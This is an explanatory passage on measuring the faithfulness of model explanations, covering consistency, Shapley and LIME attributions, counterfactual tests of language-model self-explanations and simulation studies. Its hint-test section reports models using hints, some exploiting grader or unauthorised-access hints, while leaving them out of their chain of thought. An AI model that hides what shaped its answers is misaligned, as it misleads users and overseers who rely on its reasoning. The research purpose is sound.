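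Consistency and rule sufficiency can differ. Suppose a method explains model A's decisions with "owns a home" for applicants with all three features, "has a job" for those with only a job and a letter, and "has no job" for everyone else. The bank lends when the model's output is above 0.5, so it approves everyone in the first two groups and refuses everyone in the third, and consistency is perfect. But "owns a home" is also true of homeowners without a job, whom the bank refuses. If 80 per cent of applicants have a job and a letter, 20 per cent own a home, and the two are unrelated, then 16 per cent of applicants are homeowners with a job and 4 per cent are homeowners without one. The rule sufficiency of "owns a home" is therefore 16/20, or 0.8.

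In practice, the evaluator has only a sample of *n* inputs. For each input *i*, let *Nᵢ* be the number of sampled inputs that share its explanation and *Mᵢ* the number of those that also share its prediction, with *i* itself included in both counts. The estimate is

estimated consistency = (1/*n*) Σ (*Mᵢ* − 1)/(*Nᵢ* − 1)

where an input whose explanation nobody else shares contributes 0. For rule sufficiency, *Nᵢ* counts the inputs to which the explanation applies.

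Suppose ten applicants share an explanation, and the model approves eight and refuses two. If these ten are the whole population, an applicant drawn at random gets the same decision as an approved applicant 80 per cent of the time and as a refused one 20 per cent of the time. Consistency is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the ten are only a sample, this calculation would tend to overestimate consistency, because the draw can return the same applicant, who always agrees with themselves. The estimator therefore compares each applicant only with the other nine. An approved applicant agrees with seven of them and a refused applicant agrees with one, so the estimate is (8 × 7/9 + 2 × 1/9)/10, or about 0.64.

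Consistency also measures how well someone could recover the prediction from the explanation alone. Someone who saw only the explanation these ten share, and guessed at random, saying "approve" 80 per cent of the time and "refuse" 20 per cent, would be right 68 per cent of the time, which equals the consistency. The best strategy is always to guess "approve", which would be right 80 per cent of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the error rate of this kind of random guessing is between one and two times that of the best strategy. Here the error rates are 32 per cent and 20 per cent.

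### Results for common methods

When a decision tree is used to explain a model, the explanation for each input is the path of answers that leads to its leaf. The path applies only to inputs in that leaf, so consistency and rule sufficiency are equal. Both are stricter than the label agreement used to test surrogates. For example, a leaf with eight approvals and two refusals has a label agreement of 0.8 but a consistency of 0.68.

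An anchor is a rule that gives ranges of feature values within which the model usually makes the same prediction. Its inventors judge anchors by precision, the share of inputs within those ranges that get that prediction. Rule sufficiency is the average precision. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example from Adult, a set of census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. For a 38-year-old farm worker, a loose setting produced an anchor that applied to 7,438 test records, of which 95 per cent had the same prediction as the farm worker. A strict setting raised this to 98 per cent, but the anchor applied to only 1,690 records. The number of people who received exactly the same anchor fell from 2,364 to 53, so the more precise explanation left less evidence for measuring consistency.

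SHAP is perfectly consistent in theory. Its weights add up to the score minus a constant, so two inputs with identical weights must have the same score. Gradients don't guarantee this. Under model B, every applicant has the same gradient, (0.25, 0.25, 0.3), whether the bank approves or refuses them.

LIME can also fail, as in Dasgupta and colleagues' example of a model that outputs 1 if two numbers have the same sign. The model gives (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) opposite labels, yet LIME gives both the same explanation, with a weight of 0.44 on the second number and none on the first. This happens because LIME explains whichever class the model predicted, and the nearby points that share the input's class are arranged the same way around both inputs. Printing the predicted class beside the weights would remove the conflict, but it would also make consistency perfect for any weights.

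They also tested four ways of highlighting words in film reviews, using a linear model whose weights they knew.

| Highlighted words | Estimated consistency | Estimated rule sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| An anchor | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All the words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first three rows are in the desired order. The last row is an artefact, because both of its scores should be 1 by the definitions.

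### When almost every explanation is different

No two reviews contain exactly the same words, so highlighting every word gives each review a unique explanation and leaves it alone in its group. Under the definition, each review then agrees perfectly with its group, because it is compared only with itself. The estimator excludes that comparison and records 0. Both results come from the group having only one member, so they provide no information about the explanations.

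More data does not always help in estimating consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this with two methods for explaining a model that assigns two labels equally often to an infinite set of inputs. One method gives every input a different explanation, so its consistency is 1. The other uses a hidden pairing of inputs with opposite labels and gives both members of a pair the same explanation, so its consistency is 0.5. A finite random sample will almost certainly not include both members of any pair, so no test on such a sample can distinguish the two methods.

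When explanations repeat, the evaluator needs enough inputs to see most of them at least twice. In one experiment, a decision tree explained its own predictions, so the true consistency was 1. A few records were enough for an accurate estimate when the tree had 64 leaves, but with 2,048 leaves the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 records.

The usual remedy is to treat similar explanations as the same. The table shows the estimated consistency of SHAP for the predictions of boosted trees (a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees). With exact, unrounded weights, the true consistency is 1 in every row.

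| Dataset | Unrounded | Two decimals | One decimal | Signs only | Signs of the five largest weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Chess positions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Bank marketing | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Adult | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

No column is best throughout, and Dasgupta and colleagues suggest trying several. This lets evaluators choose the rounding that gives their favoured method the best score. Rounding also changes which explanation is tested. The 0.95 score is for SHAP weights rounded to one decimal, not the three-decimal weights a user might receive.

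Grouping too coarsely creates the opposite problem. If every applicant received the same explanation and the bank approved 90 per cent of them, consistency would be 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, even though the explanation would be useless. Rounding LIME's weights to one decimal on the bank marketing data left almost no client with a unique explanation, and the consistency of 0.87 may be due in large part to one label being common. An evaluator can check this by shuffling the explanations among the inputs and recalculating consistency. Shuffling keeps the groups the same size, so any consistency that remains does not depend on what the explanations contain.

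The result also depends on the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult records into two groups with different shares of high earners, anchors had the highest consistency in one group (0.934) and SHAP in the other (0.885). They advise re-evaluating an explanation method before using it on a new population.

### Explanations that encode the output

The main weakness of consistency as a measure comes from its link to guessing the prediction, because an explanation can reveal the prediction perfectly and still be wrong about the reasons for it.

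Model C ignores the employer's letter. Suppose an attribution method still gives the letter the whole difference between an applicant's score and the baseline of 0.1. The applicant with all three features gets (0, 0.8, 0), the one with a job and a letter gets (0, 0.5, 0), and the one with only a home gets (0, 0.3, 0). Any two applicants with the same explanation have the same score, so consistency is perfect. The argument that guarantees SHAP's consistency also applies to this method, because that argument relies only on the total of the weights. SHAP follows other rules that prevent it from dividing the total this way, but consistency doesn't measure whether a method follows them.

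Rule sufficiency does little to guard against misleading explanations. For example, the rule "has a letter" has a rule sufficiency of 1 for model C on the bank's data, because everyone with a letter also has a job.

Testing the weights as predictions does catch the false attribution. This is the agreement condition that Madsen and colleagues set for Steerling-8B. For the applicant with all three features, the weights (0, 0.8, 0) imply that losing the home would not change the score, but it falls by 0.3. They also imply that losing both the job and the letter would lower the score by 0.8, but it falls by 0.5.

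The attribution (0, 0.5, 0.3) contains an error that is harder to catch. It matches both of those changes but assigns the job's effect to the letter. To expose the error, the evaluator has to remove the letter and keep the job, which creates an applicant who never occurs in the data. The weights imply that the score will drop by 0.5, but it does not change.

High consistency can also come from the design of a model. *DISCRET* (2024), by Wu, Keoliya and colleagues, describes a system that estimates how much a treatment would help a particular person. The system writes a rule that fits the person, retrieves past cases that satisfy the rule, and calculates the estimate from those cases. Two people with the same rule get the same estimate, so consistency is close to 100 per cent. When Wu and colleagues applied LIME, Shapley values, anchors and other methods to a neural network, consistency was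 extremely low in most cases.

DISCRET's rules determine its estimates, but we know this from the system's design. Its score doesn't show it, because a system that attached a meaningless code to each group of cases would score just as well. The low scores of the other methods are also hard to interpret. To find matching explanations, Wu and colleagues reduced attributions to simpler forms, such as a list of the most important features. This discards the exact amounts that SHAP's perfect consistency depends on.

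### Changing a factor in a language model's question

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, and these explanations rarely repeat word for word. Researchers therefore usually test an explanation against altered versions of the question. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) used self-consistency checks, which compare a model's explanation with the model's later behaviour. They tested three kinds of explanation: edits meant to change the answer, lists of important words, and redactions. The results depended on the kind of explanation, the model and the task, and they concluded that people should not trust these explanations in general.

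In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, 100 times. It chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and character, but never gender. They then swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same. If gender had played no part, the younger candidate should have remained the favourite. Instead, GPT-3.5 chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time.

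They turned this into a general test with four steps:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed.
2. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The causal effect of a concept is the average distance between the answer probabilities before and after the change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical.
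3. The explanation-implied effect is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as an influence on the answer.
4. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two effects across concepts. It is high when explanations mention the influential concepts often and the others rarely.

Estimates based on fifty answers per version and a handful of concepts per question are noisy, so Matton and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pools information across questions. They tested three models on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets give 90 per cent credible intervals.

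| Model | Stereotype questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three, came first on both tasks, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be due to chance.

The effects of individual concepts are more informative than the overall scores because an explanation can give a reason that had no effect or leave out one that did. In one stereotype question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent. A medical question is about the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old with signs of an eating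 disorder.

| Model and question | Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, bake sale | What the men were doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o, bake sale | How wealthy they were | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5, bake sale | What the men were doing | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5, bake sale | How wealthy they were | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, patient | Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 1.00 |
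| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, patient | Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o made both errors on the bake sale question. GPT-3.5 made only the second, because what the men were doing did affect its answer. GPT-3.5's faithfulness on this question was 0.72, a respectable score from which a reader could not tell that it had omitted wealth.

Citing a factor that didn't affect a prediction and omitting one that did cause different kinds of harm. A doctor who is wrongly told that vital signs decided a recommendation may recheck the wrong measurement. A hiring manager who reads only about skills and character will not learn that gender affected the choice. A single correlation cannot distinguish these errors, so an evaluator should report how often each occurs.

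The omission can also have a harmless cause. All three models almost always answered the bake sale question with "undetermined", and the GPT models gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, both GPT models frequently picked the man who asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues think that safety training, which discourages judgements about social groups, explains the difference. When they swapped the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help, who was now rich, but its explanations did not mention his wealth either.

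This test changes one concept at a time, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. If either of two facts in a question were enough to settle the answer, removing only one would not change the answer. An explanation that cited the removed fact would then look wrong, just as the job and the letter each look irrelevant in model A. The evaluator can guard against this by also removing related concepts together.

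### Hints that a model uses but does not mention

Many recent language models write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Developers hope to detect bad reasoning by reading these steps, but this works only if the steps include what influenced the answer.

Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' explanations agree with their predictions by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it. Models whose training led them to exploit hints more often mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends this design.

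Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download) with 498 questions on academic subjects. Each model first answered every question without a hint, then answered it six more times, each time with a different hint pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. This happened 10,276 times for the five hints that added text. The sixth only reordered the options and rarely had an effect.

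Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified whether the reasoning depended on the hint or at most mentioned it. By this classification, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended on the type of hint but little on model size.

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
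| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The percentages depend heavily on the judge. A second procedure searched the reasoning for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other language models. It put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent and the rate for the professor hint at 97.3 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent for that hint when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the second procedure and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, even if the reasoning then appears to reach the answer another way.

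The wording of the hints may also matter. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of Young's hints, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to notice and mention, but the judging criteria and the version of the model may also have differed. An acknowledgement rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the exact hints and the judge. Young also did not control for answers that would have switched after any change to the question, and the 10,276 cases may include some of these.

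Users often see only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers did. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 93 and 0 per cent. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, including the hints. Either way, an evaluator should test the text that the intended reader will see.

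*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the conclusion drawn from such tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model might see the professor's opinion, give that answer more consideration, and then write down steps that did lead to its choice. That account would be incomplete but not false. The objection is fair, because hint tests look only for factors that affected the answer but were left out of the text, and do not check whether the stated reasons had any effect. But the omission is the failure that matters to someone who needs to know whether an outside suggestion swayed the answer.

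Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young also summarises, tested the written steps more directly. They cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. If corrupting the steps does not change the answer, the answer probably did not depend on them. This dependence varied considerably between tasks.

### Predicting a model's answers from its explanation

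A simulation test measures whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers. The reader sees a question, the model's answer and a slightly altered question, then predicts the model's answer to the altered one. The evaluator compares the accuracy of these predictions with and without the explanation.

Readers have to predict the model's answer, including its mistakes, and this is easy to get wrong. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a language model as the reader and tells it not to assume that the model it is predicting will answer correctly, even when the question seems simple.

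Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the largest of the recent simulation tests. They argue that hint tests will become less useful as models stop falling for hints, whereas any model should change its answer when a relevant fact changes. They express the benefit of an explanation as a share of the possible improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

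If readers are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, the normalised gain is 0.1/0.3, or about 33 per cent. A negative gain means the explanation misled them.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions required a yes-or-no prediction about a real record, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave. For these, the altered question used another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five language models, some of them among the 18, served as readers. Explanations improved the readers' predictions of the models' answers for every model tested, with normalised gains from 11 to 37 per cent.

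This design also deals with explanations that encode the output. The reader already knows the original answer, so the gain from an explanation that only repeats it should be close to zero.

A gain could still come from sensible remarks about the topic that any capable model might make. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

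| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better than another model's in every family, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But the advantage is only about 2 to 4 percentage points. Explanations from a model without access to the other's internal processing provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain, perhaps because the models weigh the same facts in similar ways. So although the full gain is good evidence that explanations are useful, only the small difference is evidence that a model can report something particular to itself.

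The average also hides the worst cases, the between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations for which all five readers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car go straight on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women. Normalised gains were lowest on moral dilemmas, at 6 per cent, and highest on diabetes predictions, at 43 per cent.

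Using real records keeps the altered questions plausible, but it limits what the test can detect. On the bank's data, the explanations "the job and the home" and "the letter and the home" lead to the same predictions about model C, because no real applicant has a job without a letter. The true explanation and the false one would therefore score as equally useful in a simulation test on those records.

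The readers in that study were language models, and people may benefit less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered general-knowledge questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

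In the same study, language models gained much more from explanations than people did. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and about 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, so it was a poor substitute for them. The effect of explanations also depended on how Hong and Roth altered the questions. Volunteers gained 6 points when the new question included an extra fact, but lost 2 when GPT-3.5 had written the new question.

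The volunteers' notes suggest why their confidence exceeded their accuracy. They did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. In other cases, they abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation. One volunteer reasoned that because the explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

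## Measuring how important a feature is

Prose explanations like GPT-4's name factors without saying how much each one matters. An attribution gives amounts, but a weight of 0.3 for home ownership could mean three different things. It could be how much owning a home raised this applicant's score. It could be how much worse the model would predict, across all applicants, if the home ownership data were scrambled. Or it could be how much accuracy the bank would lose if it never asked about home ownership and trained the best model it could on the other features. This third measure depends on the data rather than on any one model. A feature can matter a lot by one of these measures and not at all by another.

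### Four measures

The leave-one-out weight concerns one score. The evaluator removes one feature and leaves the rest in place:

leave-one-out weight of *i* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*∖{*i*})

If the applicant with all three features loses one of them, model A's score drops only when that feature is the home, because the job and the letter can replace each other. The weights are therefore (0, 0, 0.3).

The Shapley value also concerns one score, but it averages the feature's effect over different sets of features already present:

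Shapley value of *i* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* that excludes feature *i*. |*S*| is the number of features in the set, *n* is the total number, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* keep their values. The factorials give the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. An evaluator can therefore start from the baseline, add the features one at a time, record each change in the score, and average over all orders. Model A has six:

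| Order | Job adds | Letter adds | Home adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job before letter (three orders) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Letter before job (three orders) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 |

Permutation importance concerns the model's error over a dataset. The evaluator measures the error on test data, shuffles one feature's values among the rows, and measures the error again without retraining:

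permutation importance of *i* = error with *i* shuffled − error on the intact data

Refit importance concerns any model that someone could train. The evaluator deletes the feature from the data, trains again, and compares the best results:

refit importance of *i* = lowest error without *i* − lowest error with every feature

ROAR applies the same idea to pixels.

The table compares the four measures on models A and C, with weights in the order job, letter, home. As before, 80 per cent of applicants have a job and a letter, and 20 per cent own a home, independently. The error is the mean squared error, and the models' scores are assumed to equal the true probabilities of repayment.

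| Measure | Model A | Model C | "Twice as important" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | (0, 0, 0.3) | (0.5, 0, 0.3) | Losing this feature alone lowers the score twice as much |
| Shapley | (0.25, 0.25, 0.3) | (0.5, 0, 0.3) | This feature gets twice the share of the difference from the baseline score |
| Permutation | (0.040, 0.040, 0.029) | (0.080, 0, 0.029) | Shuffling this feature adds twice as much error |
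| Refit | (0, 0, 0.014) | (0, 0, 0.014) | The best model without this feature has twice the increase in error |

The home ranks first for model A by three of the measures and last by permutation importance. Shuffling the job column gives some applicants without a job a false "yes", which raises their scores by 0.5, and squaring gives these large errors more weight. Squaring also makes the job's permutation importance in model C 2.8 times the home's, although its effect on the score is 1.7 times the home's. Refit importance is the same for both models and, like ROAR, assigns the job zero importance even in model C.

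Främling, Westberg and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values*, argue that LIME and Shapley values measure influence, which mixes a feature's importance with how favourable its current value is. They define a feature's importance as the range of outputs the model can produce when only that feature changes, divided by the model's whole output range. In their example, one input can move the output over 72 per cent of its range and another over 18 per cent, so they call the first about four times as important. By this definition, the home has an importance of 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 per cent, in model A, even for an applicant who doesn't own one. But the job and the letter still get zero for an applicant who has both, because this measure also changes only one feature at a time.

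### Shares of a total

Leave-one-out weights for model A add up to 0.3, although removing all the features would lower the model's output for the applicant by 0.8. In other models, the sum is too large. Robnik-Šikonja gives the example of a model that predicts whether an odd number of three yes-or-no features are "yes", with a fourth feature that is irrelevant. For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the model gives the correct class, "even", a probability of 1. Without any one of the first three values, that probability falls to 0.5 because both classes are equally likely. Each relevant feature therefore has a leave-one-out weight of 0.5, and the irrelevant one has a weight of 0.

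The three drops of 0.5 can't be shares of one total here, because they sum to 1.5 and the features together raise the probability by only 0.5, from 0.5 with no values known to 1 with all of them known. Knowing one or two of the three relevant values leaves the probability at 0.5, so the whole rise comes when the last one is added. Each feature is last in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is a third of 0.5, or about 0.167. Both measures are correct, but they measure different things: leave-one-out weights show how far the probability falls when any one feature is removed, and Shapley values divide the total rise among the features.

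Shapley values always divide the total exactly, a property called additivity, completeness or local accuracy:

Σ *wᵢ* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(baseline)

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of feature *i*. If the baseline is a set of sampled inputs, their average score replaces *f*(baseline). Additivity ensures that the weights account for the whole difference and count no part of it twice. It does not ensure that any single weight is right, as the false attribution (0, 0.8, 0) for model C showed. It also does not mean that the model itself adds up separate effects.

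Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, illustrate this last point with a model of *Titanic* survival that gives a two-year-old boy in second class a 96 per cent chance of surviving. They added his features in two different orders and recorded how much each one changed the prediction, in percentage points.

| Order | Sex | Ticket class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, class, age | −19 | −7 | +81 |
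| Sex, age, class | −19 | +48 | +27 |

Both rows add up to the same total. Second class counts against the boy when his age is unknown, because most second-class passengers were adults. Once the model has his age, second class counts strongly in his favour, because most children travelled in third. SHAP gives class a single weight of +24, which hides this dependence. Gosiewska and Biecek propose reporting age and class as a pair, which adds about 75 points in either order.

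### Monotonicity

If someone changes a model to rely on a feature more, the feature's weight should not fall. In the notation of the Shapley formula, with *v*′ for the changed model, the rule is:

if *v*′(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*′(*S*) ≥ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) for every *S*, then *wᵢ*′ ≥ *wᵢ*

In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) show that a widely used measure of feature importance violates consistency. They compare two small decision trees that predict a patient's risk from fever and cough. The first outputs 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. The second adds 10 to the output for every patient with a cough, so it relies more on cough.

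The measure is gain, the total reduction in error from a tree's questions about a feature. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, an earlier version of the work, calculate it with mean squared error. They assume that the trees predict perfectly and that a quarter of the patients have each combination of symptoms. The weights follow from the trees' outputs:

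1. The first tree asks about fever, then cough. With no questions, the best guess is the average, 20, and the mean squared error is 1,200. The fever question reduces it to 800 and the cough question to 0, so fever gets 400 and cough gets 800.
2. The second tree asks about cough, then fever. The error starts at 1,425, falls to 800 after the cough question, and reaches 0 after the fever question. Cough gets 625 and fever gets 800.

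Cough's weight has fallen from 800 to 625, and cough now ranks below fever, although it has the larger effect in the second tree. The order of the questions causes this. A high risk requires both symptoms, so whichever question comes last receives most of the credit.

| Measure | First tree: fever, cough | Second tree: fever, cough |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 400, 800 | 800, 625 |
| Shapley, patient with both symptoms | 30, 30 | 30, 35 |
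| Permutation importance | 1,600, 1,600 | 1,600, 2,050 |

Shapley values and permutation importance both change in the right direction when a model relies more or less on a feature. Lundberg and colleagues report that, for a given way of representing missing features, SHAP values are the only additive attributions that obey monotonicity and assign zero to missing features. Without the additivity requirement, SHAP values would not be unique, because leave-one-out weights also obey monotonicity.

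Monotonicity is a weak check on size, because a method could raise cough's weight by only a thousandth of a point and still pass. It also doesn't apply when a change makes a feature matter more in some situations and less in others. Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the credit in the first tree, and the most popular answer was an equal split, which is the Shapley division. This shows that people find that division natural, which is evidence of plausibility rather than fidelity.

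### How baselines, correlated features and scales change the weights

The Shapley formula leaves open what *v*(*S*) does about absent features. The table gives three choices for the applicant with all three features.

| Values of the absent features | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0.25, 0.25, 0.3) | (0.5, 0, 0.3) |
| Those of a random past applicant | (0.05, 0.05, 0.24) | (0.1, 0, 0.24) |
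| Those of a random past applicant who matches on the known features | (0.05, 0.05, 0.24) | (0.05, 0.05, 0.24) |

The job is the most important feature in model C when the baseline is zero, but the home is most important when the baseline uses values from past applicants. The home also ranked first on comprehensiveness with sampling.

The last two rows use what Sarpong and Commey call marginal and conditional values, which they note agree only when the features are independent. In model C, conditional values give the letter a weight of 0.05 even though the formula doesn't use it, because knowing about the letter reveals whether the applicant has a job. All four small models get identical conditional weights. Främling and colleagues suggest conditional values for studying the real outcome and marginal values for studying the model itself. A report of "SHAP" values may contain either kind,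 because Lundberg and colleagues define SHAP with conditional values, while Främling and colleagues calculated marginal ones.

Near-duplicate features also lower each other's weights. Suppose the bank starts to record payslips, which every applicant with a job has, and model A adds its 0.5 if the applicant has any of a job, a letter or a payslip. With a baseline of zero, the job's Shapley value falls from 0.25 to 0.167, while the home's stays at 0.3. Being employed still adds 0.5 in total, but a reader who looks only at the ranking will see the home further ahead than before. Grouping the three records and giving them one weight avoids this. Nair and colleagues grouped measures of late payment in this way.

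The choice between probabilities and log-odds can change the order of the weights as well as their sizes. Suppose owning a home added 0.24 to model A's score instead of 0.3. The Shapley values would be (0.25, 0.25, 0.24) on the probability scale, with the job ahead of the home, but (1.25, 1.25, 1.35) on the log-odds scale, with the home ahead. This happens because a rise of one percentage point adds more log-odds near 0 or 1 than in the middle of the scale, and although the job's increase is larger, a larger share of it falls in the middle. Neither order is wrong, so a report of weights needs to state the scale.

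### What complete and linear attributions cannot tell a user

A weight of +0.5 for income means that income contributed 0.5 to an applicant's score, not that earning more would raise it, although the applicant will probably conclude that it would. Two models that use only income could both give a score of 0.2 at the baseline and 0.7 at the applicant's income of £50,000. In one, the score rises steadily with income. In the other, it reaches 0.8 at £45,000 and is already falling at £50,000. Additivity forces the weight to be 0.5 in both cases, although a raise would increase the score in the first model and reduce it in the second.

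*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its weights add up to the difference from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the weight it would have if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

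In their set-up, a user sees only the weights for one input and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model near that input, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". Specificity is the worst-case chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance of rejecting it when the second is true. For any rule the user might apply to the weights,

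specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the weights and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, so no rule beats guessing. The proof constructs a model with any chosen combination of weight and behaviour near the input. It does this by adjusting the model's behaviour far from the input, which can change the weight through the baseline but doesn't affect the answer to the user's question. The construction needs a flexible class of models, such as neural networks. It doesn't work for linear models, for which the weights do answer the question.

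The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem also arises in ordinary trained models. For a family of simple curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *a* drawn at random, they prove that under stated conditions the weight's sign does not match the curve's direction between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tried to predict from the weights whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

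This doesn't undermine Shapley values as shares of a difference, but it does undermine an inference that people often draw from them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. They propose testing the model directly instead. For a test of whether a model depends on ten pixels that may form a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90 per cent of real dependences with no false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly. The bank would need far fewer runs to find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, because it can enter a higher income and see how the output changes.

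### Irrelevant features with large weights

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to Shapley values on different grounds, in a series of papers that includes *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability* (2024). They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. *Explainability is Not a Game* applies this definition to a model that predicts how many activities each student at an imaginary college will join. The model predicts one activity for every honours student, whatever their background or subject, so for an honours student from a city who studies science, only honours status is relevant. Yet the SHAP scores are 0 for honours status, 0.083 for city background and −0.5 for science.

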